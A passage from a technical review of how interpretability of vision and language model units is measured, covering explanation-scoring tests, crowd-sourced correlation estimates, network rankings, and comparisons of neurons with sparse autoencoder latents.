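Oikarinen and colleagues turned this argument into two tests that any score for explanations should pass. Both start with a text that is right about a unit and the list of inputs that fit it:

- The missing labels test removes about half of the inputs from the list at random, as if the text were too specific.
- The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, as if the text were too general.

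The score should drop in both tests. For the dog unit, removing half of the dogs leaves precision at 100%, and adding 500 random images leaves recall at 100%, so each fails one test. The researchers compared 18 measures on idealized units and on real ones from vision and language models. A measure passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every version of the tests.

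They also tested the measures on units with a known meaning, such as the output unit for an image category. A good measure should rank correct pairs of units and texts above incorrect ones. In the last column, a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores close to 0.

| Measure | Units whose score fell with missing labels | Units whose score fell with extra labels | Ranking of known texts |
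|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation over top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

A detection test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating inputs measures balanced accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating input fits the explanation better than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the forced-choice study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel as roughly measuring AUC, although its participants saw images and no written explanations. Both metrics mostly fail on units that rarely activate, where even a far too general explanation correctly rules out nearly all non-activating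 inputs.

The bottom row matters for simulation because, to save money, researchers usually run it on a mixture of top exemplars and random inputs. With 25 of the dog unit's top 50 images and 25 random ones, the correlation would rise from 0.31 to about 0.96 for "dalmatian" and from 0.35 to about 0.77 for "animal". All three explanations look good on this mixture because it contains so many dalmatians.

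Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient. A measure that fails one can still be useful. Balanced accuracy, for example, failed the extra labels test but ranked the known texts almost as well as overlap, which passed both tests. Real explanations don't go wrong by adding random inputs, so the researchers also tried replacing the random additions with real broader categories, and the results were essentially the same.

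### Measuring correlation without labelling everything

Correlation over all inputs did best in these tests, but it is expensive to measure with people because they have to judge whether each image fits the explanation. With three raters per image and 50,000 images, evaluating one explanation costs about $600. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces two ways to reduce this cost.

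The first is to choose the images more carefully. In a random sample of 180 images from the dog example, there would be a 41% chance of seeing no dalmatians at all, and then nobody could estimate the correlation for "dalmatian". Let $\bar a_i$ be the unit's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ the degree to which the image fits the text, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is the average of their products over all $N$ images:

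$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar a_i\,\bar c_i.$$

Images with a large product affect the score most, so the researchers show them to raters more often. They don't know $\bar c_i$ in advance, so they estimate it roughly with SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They draw 80% of the sample according to this estimate and 20% at random, so that no image is excluded. If image $i$ has a probability $q_i$ of being drawn, they multiply its product by $1/(N q_i)$. An image that is ten times as likely to appear as in a random sample counts for a tenth as much, so showing it more often doesn't inflate the score. This method, called importance sampling, needed about one-thirteenth as many images for the same accuracy.

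The second improvement deals with mistakes by raters. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 23% of the time. If one worker with this error rate went through all 10,000 images looking for dalmatians, they would mark fewer than 40 of the real ones and about 2,300 other images. Majority votes reduce the problem but ignore how rare the concept is. Bayes' rule takes this into account. If the prior probability that an image fits is $\pi$, and $k$ of $m$ raters say that it does, the odds that it really fits are

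$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{0.77}{0.23}\right)^{2k-m}.$$

With $\pi = 0.05$, an image with three votes out of three has a 66% probability of fitting, and one with two out of three has only a 15% probability. A majority vote would treat both as certain to fit. The researchers can also use SigLIP's estimate for each image as $\pi$, which combines the model's output with the human ratings. Pooling the ratings this way cut the number needed per image to about a third.

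Together, the two methods reduced the cost of a study of 1,000 explanations from about $90,000 to $2,160, a roughly 40-fold saving. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported a much larger saving, from $108,000 to $720. It estimated the raters' error rate at 13% from a trial with only five neurons, and used two raters and 90 images per explanation. The final version's figure is more reliable because it used a trial with ten neurons, and then three raters and 180 images per explanation.

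### Which methods write the best explanations

The $2,160 paid for a comparison of five methods on 100 neurons each from ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Every explanation in the comparison was a single description. The scores are correlations, averaged over the two networks:

| Method | How it finds an explanation | Score with SigLIP's guesses as the prior | Score with the same prior for every image |
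|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Chooses the concept that best predicts activations over the whole range | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches concepts to the neuron using CLIP | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | Chooses the category label that best separates high from low activations | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | Lets a language model inspect exemplars and create or edit images | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Uses language models to describe the top exemplars | 0.10 | 0.09 |

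Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations succeeded because it uses the whole activation range, and that the two methods based on language models did worse because they focus on the top exemplars and write overly specific explanations, which is the "dalmatian" mistake. The explanations from these two methods also varied more in quality. MAIA sometimes wrote the best explanation of any method, but at other times it wrote only "Undetermined Selectivity".

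The first column of scores may overstate the lead of Linear Explanations. The tested version uses SigLIP to find its concepts, and SigLIP also supplies the prior, so the method may benefit from errors that the two steps share. On the vision transformer, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is 0.088 with SigLIP's guesses as the prior, but 0.008 with the same prior for every image (p = 0.43). On ResNet-50, the lead falls from 0.045 to 0.024 (p = 0.06). Extra noise from the raters would reduce all the scores, but on the transformer Linear Explanations lost 58% of its score and CLIP-Dissect lost 40%. Members of the same research group also developed both methods.

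A separate test gives Linear Explanations some support that doesn't depend on SigLIP's judgments of the images. For each category in three new datasets, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was closest to the category's name and measured how well it recognized that category. Neurons chosen with Linear Explanations did best on two of the datasets and practically tied with those chosen with CLIP-Dissect on the third.

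All five methods scored low. One reason is that many neurons don't have a single meaning. Neuron 108 of ResNet-50's last stage responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no short description of one thing fits it well. The transformer had a few much clearer neurons, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats, with correlations above 0.5. Another reason is that the raters agreed only weakly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer. In the smaller trial, three of the researchers rated images themselves and reached 0.77.

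### Units that are easier to recognize than to describe

Paulo and Belrose left written explanations out of their intruder task because a poor explanation can make an interpretable latent look uninterpretable. Across their 56 latents, detection scores correlated at only 0.50 with people's accuracy in that task. With so few latents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.67, and random error in the human scores probably lowers the measured correlation. Still, some latents clearly look better in one test than in the other.

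A unit might respond to a particular kind of worn, bluish metal surface. After seeing nine examples, a person might easily recognize a tenth, but the description "worn bluish metal" also fits many surfaces that don't activate the unit. A better description might require technical terms that most raters don't know. *Beyond Top Activations* acknowledges that a study with crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over complex ones that require specialist knowledge. A text-based score would then underrate the unit, even though people can recognize what it responds to.

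It is unclear how often this happens. A more capable explainer raises scores only up to a point, but scores should rise much more if the explainer were usually the main problem. Explanations that people wrote for 100 latents had a median fuzzing accuracy of 75%, compared with 76% for Llama 3.1 70B, 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 70% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The remaining errors may occur because the latents are hard to put into words or unclear to everyone, or because the scorer can't use a better explanation.

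To find out whether a unit is hard to recognize or its written explanation is inadequate, a researcher could give two groups of people the same queries, one with reference exemplars and the other with only the explanation. If the first group scored 90% and the second 60%, the unit would be recognizable and the explanation inadequate. If both scored near chance, the unit itself would probably be hard to recognize. The second group could also do better, for example if the explanation named a pattern that people overlooked in the exemplars. The queries would have to include moderately activating inputs and near misses, because otherwise an explanation that is too narrow ("dalmatian") or too broad ("animal") could score as well as the correct one ("dog").

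## Comparing networks, neurons and sparse autoencoder latents

Researchers also average interpretability scores over many units to rank networks or to compare neurons with SAE latents. Some of the resulting claims are surprising. For example, GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, is the most interpretable of the 835 image networks in the largest ranking.

### Nine networks tested on people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested whether larger networks and larger datasets make units easier to understand. Larger networks might help because they have more units, so they could represent each feature in its own unit instead of superposing several in one. More data might help because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on features people recognize.

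Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose nine networks that differ in size, design, training data and resistance to adversarial images (pictures altered to fool a classifier). The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included two architectures, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, in both a version trained on ImageNet and a CLIP version trained on a far larger set of images from the web.

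With natural exemplars, people scored around 80% on every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. People scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but did not predict people's scores, and neither did the similarity between a network's decisions and people's. With feature visualizations, scores tended to fall as network accuracy rose. The exception was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, on which people scored significantly higher than on every other network except GoogLeNet.

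This is good evidence against a large benefit from scale. A small benefit could have gone unnoticed, because the study had enough units to detect a ten-point difference between two networks but not a much smaller one. Some of the differences between networks may also be due to layer type, since GoogLeNet's units all came from the ends of its modules, the transformers' units from their feedforward layers, and the other networks' units from a mixture of layer types.

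An average can also stay flat while the differences between groups of units grow. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) separates neurons that have counterparts in other networks from those that don't, and predicts that the matched neurons become more selective relative to the rest as networks grow. If the rest became less selective at the same time, the average over a random sample of 84 units would change little.

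### 835 networks tested by a program

Zimmermann and colleagues computed the MIS, which uses an image-similarity model in place of people in the forced-choice test, for nearly every unit of 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. This range is barely wider than the smallest difference between two networks that the human study could reliably detect, so it is unsurprising that people scored about the same on all nine networks it tested.

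The best units score about equally well across networks, with the top 5% above roughly 0.95 in most of them. Networks differ mainly in their lowest-scoring units. Those with the widest spread of scores have two separate groups of units, a large one with ordinary scores and a smaller one with scores only slightly above 0.5.

A network's average score doesn't show whether it has a group of especially interpretable units. For example, two networks would both average about 0.80 if every unit in the first scored 0.80, while in the second 71% of units scored 0.90 and the rest scored 0.55. Someone who wants to understand every unit would probably prefer the first network, but someone who needs a few clear units to study would prefer the second.

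More accurate networks tended to have a lower average MIS. In the plot of all 835 networks, the correlation between average MIS and ImageNet accuracy is −0.54, and the rank correlation is −0.59 (the paper's text gives −0.5 and −0.55). Accuracy therefore accounts for about 30% of the variation in average MIS. The human study did not find this relationship with natural exemplars, but that is weak evidence against it, because a correlation across nine networks has to reach about 0.67 to be significant.

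It is less clear that accuracy itself lowers the score. The 835 networks include dozens of versions of the same few architectures, so they are far from 835 independent observations. Newer architectures also tend to be more accurate and use different kinds of layers. Units from LayerNorm, the normalization layer typical of transformers, scored lower on average than units from convolutional or linear layers. If newer networks contain more low-scoring layer types, accuracy and the MIS would be negatively correlated even if greater accuracy did not make units harder to understand. Comparing networks within one architecture would help separate these explanations.

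### Depth, width and training time

Zimmermann and colleagues also compared layers by depth. The average MIS starts high near the input, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily and drops again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and score is 0.85. This correlation was computed from 30 averages, each over a large group of layers, so it shows a clear trend but doesn't mean that depth predicts the score of any particular layer well.

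People's scores were strongly related to depth only in the two CLIP networks, where later layers were easier. The human study covered just 84 units spread over each network, so it could easily have missed a weaker trend in the others. If the difference is real, it suggests that training on large web datasets makes late layers easier to understand and early ones harder.

Wider layers also had higher scores, as expected if extra units reduce the need for superposition, but the evidence for this trend is weaker. The researchers sorted layers into five groups by relative width, and for convolutional and linear layers the rank correlation was 0.70. If width had no effect, a correlation at least this high would still occur about 12% of the time. Later layers tend to be wider in many networks, so the apparent effect of width could be an effect of depth.

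The training experiment followed one ResNet-50 through 100 epochs (passes through ImageNet). Its average MIS jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, higher than that of any of the 835 fully trained networks. The MIS then declined for the rest of training, while accuracy kept improving.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, because these bring quick gains, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize. A simple detector might respond to blue, which makes a fish somewhat more likely. The exemplars they examined from units whose scores dropped sharply fit this account.

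This explanation of the decline is plausible, but a program gave all the scores, and it might have more trouble with complex features than people do. DreamSim has been checked against human answers only on fully trained networks. Testing people on the same units after the first and last epochs would show how much of the decline is real. Even if all of it is real, it reflects how the score works as much as the effect of training, because a network that mostly sorts pictures by colour and simple shapes can score very well.

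### Foundation models

Most of the networks in these rankings are classifiers, but many current applications are built by adapting a foundation model, which has learned general-purpose representations from a large dataset. In 2026, Colin and colleagues compared four foundation models with two supervised vision transformers, which had learned from category labels. They tested SAE latents with the click task, in which a participant points to where a latent should activate in a new photograph.

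| Model | Training | Localizability | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.433 |

Every foundation model scored significantly lower than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop features that work well for the task but make little sense to people.

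The gap in localizability depends heavily on ViT-B, though. ViT-S, the other supervised model, practically tied with CLIP and DINOv3. With the HSIC heatmaps, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell to fourth place. The supervised models' advantage is more consistent in the written descriptions. Different people's descriptions of a latent agreed more for either supervised model than for any foundation model, and they also fit the exemplars better.

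The choice of latents may have helped the supervised models too, because the researchers tested only those that mattered most for naming a photograph's category. Supervised models are trained to name categories, so these latents may represent what those models do best. A foundation model also has to represent many other things, and selecting its latents with a different task might have yielded ones that are easier to understand.

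Each model's score also depends on the SAE trained on it. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE per model from a different random start. Between 50% and 84% of the original latents had a reasonably close match in the second set. Using only these stable latents changed each model's localizability by at most 3.3 points, so unstable latents don't explain the ranking.

### What six models can establish

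The best predictor of a model's localizability was how focal its activations are, meaning how much they concentrate in small parts of the image (a correlation of 0.91). This makes sense, because people can more easily point to what a latent responds to when it activates on a turtle's eye than when it activates faintly across a whole beach. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2, but CLIP did just as well as DINOv3 without such an objective.

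With six models, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.99. Focal activations may also correlate with another property that matters more. A second measure, how well the heatmaps compress, showed a trend in the same direction but was significant only for agreement between descriptions. In the nine-network study, units with more localized activations were not reliably easier for people. That study compared individual units in a task that didn't require pointing, so both results could be right.

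The small sample matters even more for the claim in the paper's title, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Localizability did not correlate significantly with ImageNet accuracy, and Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But the correlation they measured was −0.48 (95% interval about −0.93 to 0.54), nearly the same as the MIS study found across 835 networks. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of six models would detect it only about one time in six. The two studies therefore don't disagree about the size of the relationship, but Colin and colleagues tested too few networks to detect it.

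### Neurons against learned directions

A ranking of networks also depends on what counts as a unit. In the 2024 study that tried to block the subject shortcut, Colin and colleagues wanted to know whether people understand neurons or learned directions better. They built matched pairs:

1. Take one of 80 neurons and find the 300 images that activate it most.
2. Record the whole layer's activations on these images and break them down into ten directions. The method, non-negative matrix factorization, resembles an SAE in that it rewrites each state as a weighted sum of dictionary directions, but it allows no negative numbers.
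3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten.
4. Rank the same 2,900 images by the neuron and by the direction, and build forced-choice trials from each ranking.

People did better with the directions in both networks tested. Zimmermann and colleagues made a similar comparison with the MIS and real SAEs, on one layer of each of two networks:

| Comparison | Neurons | Learned directions |
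|---|---|---|
| People, ResNet-50 (Colin and colleagues) | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| People, VGG16 (Colin and colleagues) | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| MIS, one GoogLeNet layer (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 0.912 | about 0.90 to 0.92 |
| MIS, one ResNet-50 layer (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 0.854 | 0.892 to 0.922 |

The MIS paper's main text reports no systematic difference between SAE latents and neurons. That fits the GoogLeNet layer but not the ResNet-50 layer, where all eight SAE settings scored higher than the neurons. The best SAEs reached about 0.92 on both layers, so the results differ mainly because GoogLeNet's neurons already scored high.

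The human result also needs a caveat. Suppose a neuron's top 300 images show 180 cats and 120 cars. The procedure would probably keep a cat direction, and people would do well on it. The mixture would lower the neuron's score, but nobody tests whether the cars, or the other nine directions, are equally clear. The experiment therefore shows that a layer often contains a clearer direction close to a given neuron, but not that a complete dictionary would be clearer than a complete set of neurons, which Colin and colleagues leave to future work. They did check that the chosen directions influenced the network's classifications about as much as the neurons did.

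Switching from neurons to directions also changed the ranking of the networks. ResNet-50 and VGG16 were practically tied on neurons, but ResNet-50 was significantly ahead on directions. Colin and colleagues found that ResNet-50's directions were spread over more neurons and at first took this as a sign of greater superposition, but in the abstract of the journal version they call it only "consistent with" representations that are potentially more superposed. They also present the human ranking as contradicting the MIS, on which VGG16 scores higher (0.893 to 0.874). But those MIS scores are for neurons, and people also did very slightly better with VGG16's neurons.

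*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides evidence that, in AlexNet, even principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, are easier to understand than neurons. SAEs may therefore not be the only way to find units that are more interpretable than neurons.

The best-known comparison in language models favours SAEs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 latents, and a human rater scored the latents much higher than the neurons. Colin and colleagues point out that the rater was one of the paper's authors and that the ratings covered 162 units. The rater did not know which units were neurons and which were latents. This guards against favouritism, but the scores still depend on one person's idea of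 what counts as interpretable.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The range of exemplars probably explains much of the disagreement. Bricken and colleagues' rater saw examples from across each unit's activation range, while the image studies used only the extremes. For example, the cat-and-car unit looked perfectly clear at the extremes, but its score fell by more than 20 points when the queries could come from anywhere in its active range. An SAE that split it into a cat latent and a car latent could recover those points, but a test using only the extremes would not show the improvement because the original unit already scores so well there.

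Many SAE latents are exactly zero on a large share of images, so their "weakest" images are close to an arbitrary selection. A neuron usually does have a distinct set of weakest images, which may share a colour or a subject. Test-takers can then recognise the weak query and choose the other one. Latents mostly lack this clue, which would make the MIS comparison understate the benefit of SAEs. This is less of a problem for the language study, whose rater judged units from examples without having to choose between two queries.

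*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) assesses SAEs by adapting the simulation score from language models to images. A program writes a caption for each patch of an image. A language model reads the captions and activations from five of a latent's top-activating images and infers what the latent responds to. A language model then uses this explanation to predict the latent's activation on each patch of ten other images, five top-activating and five random.

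They compared the simulation score with standard measures of SAEs, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs the original activations, how few latents it uses at a time and how similar a latent's top images are. The measures did not correlate with one another or with the simulation score. An SAE that scores well on one measure can therefore be mediocre on another, and whether an SAE outperforms neurons could also depend on the measure.

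The adapted score also has limits. The language model receives captions instead of images, so a latent that responds to a texture the captions leave out will score badly, even if the texture is obvious to people. The mixture of top and random images can also reward explanations that are too narrow or too broad, such as "dalmatian" and "animal" for the dog unit. The score is therefore one more measurement to compare with the others and shouldn't be used as the standard for judging them.

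The disagreement would be easier to resolve if someone tested neurons and SAE latents from the same layer on several tasks, using both top-activating exemplars and exemplars from the whole activation range. If the SAE's advantage grew as the exemplars became less extreme, the choice of exemplars would explain the conflicting results. If the advantage depended mostly on the layer, some layers might not need an SAE.

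### The late-2026 case for neurons

Several researchers have recently argued that neurons are better units than the superposition hypothesis suggests. Their evidence comes from measurements other than accuracy on an identification task, so it doesn't directly contradict the scores above.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of one model's neurons have a single main function, but this criterion is looser than an exemplar test in two ways. First, Cammarata counts positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron can qualify even if it has unrelated functions for the two signs. Second, the function only has to be the main one, so a neuron that responds mostly to cats and occasionally to cars could qualify, though the cars would lower its score in an exemplar test whose queries covered its whole activation range.

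Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once, doing so in about 1% of cases or fewer. This is useful to someone tracing a single decision, because the context will usually settle which of a neuron's meanings applies. But a neuron with two meanings could also produce such a low figure. Suppose a neuron responds to two concepts that occur independently, each in 1% of inputs. Both occur in 0.01% of inputs and at least one occurs in 1.99%, so both are present in only 0.5% of the cases in which the neuron is active. Superposition relies on such coincidences being rare, so their rarity alone is not evidence against it.

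In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, the sets of units that together produce a behaviour. They found that the neurons of a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE latents. A researcher who wants to know which units cause an answer may therefore not need an SAE. However, a circuit with few neurons would still be hard to understand if people could not recognize what those neurons respond to.

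*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) offers some evidence on how monosemantic neurons could arise. It trained small networks on artificial clustered data. Many neurons specialized in one cluster, and a substantial fraction of these activated mostly on inputs from that cluster. This shows that training can produce monosemantic neurons, but not how common they are in practice, because real text and photographs don't form such neat clusters.

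### When negative activations have a job of their own

Cammarata counts positive and negative activations separately, which matters for any test that uses minimally activating images as contrast. If strongly negative activations have their own function, those images are exemplars of that function rather than neutral examples of what the unit ignores.

A unit's negative values can hardly have a function if the network replaces them with zero right after the unit, but many other units pass their negative values on. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons whose activations on one language differ clearly from those on all the others. Of the English-specific neurons, 63% to 72% had a negative average activation on English text, so methods that count only positive activations would miss them.

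The researchers also used these neurons to steer a model's output. Neurons with positive activations on English were more effective at making the model write English, but only those with negative activations on English could make it switch from English to another language. The experiment compared two groups of neurons, not the positive and negative activations of one neuron, but it shows that a negative activation can carry information the model uses. The top exemplars of a neuron with negative activations on English might be texts in various other languages, while its lowest-ranked texts would be clearly English.

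A forced-choice test can't tell which side people understood. Suppose that a test-taker recognizes the strong query with probability $a$, recognizes the weak one with probability $b$, and guesses if both fail. If the two are independent, the probability of a correct answer is

$$p = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)(1 - b).$$

Three very different units can then get the same score:

| What people recognize | $a$ | $b$ | Score with the most negative images as contrast | Score with near-zero images as contrast |
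|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the positive side | 0.90 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Only the negative side | 0 | 0.90 | 95% | 50% |
| Both sides, moderately well | 0.68 | 0.68 | 95% | 84% |

The last column assumes that near-zero images have nothing in common, so $b$ is 0. Only this version of the test measures how well people understand the positive side.

The MIS has the same problem, because a unit and its negative always have exactly the same MIS, even if one responds clearly to stripes and the other to nothing anyone can name. Reversing a unit's sign swaps its strong and weak references and its strong and weak queries, which leaves the result of the formula unchanged.

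A better procedure is to test a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, each against inputs with activations near zero, and to report two scores per neuron. This would also make comparisons with SAEs fairer. The latents of most SAEs can't be negative, so an SAE would need at least two of them to represent a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative. With a single score, that neuron is evaluated on both behaviors but compared with a latent that represents only one.
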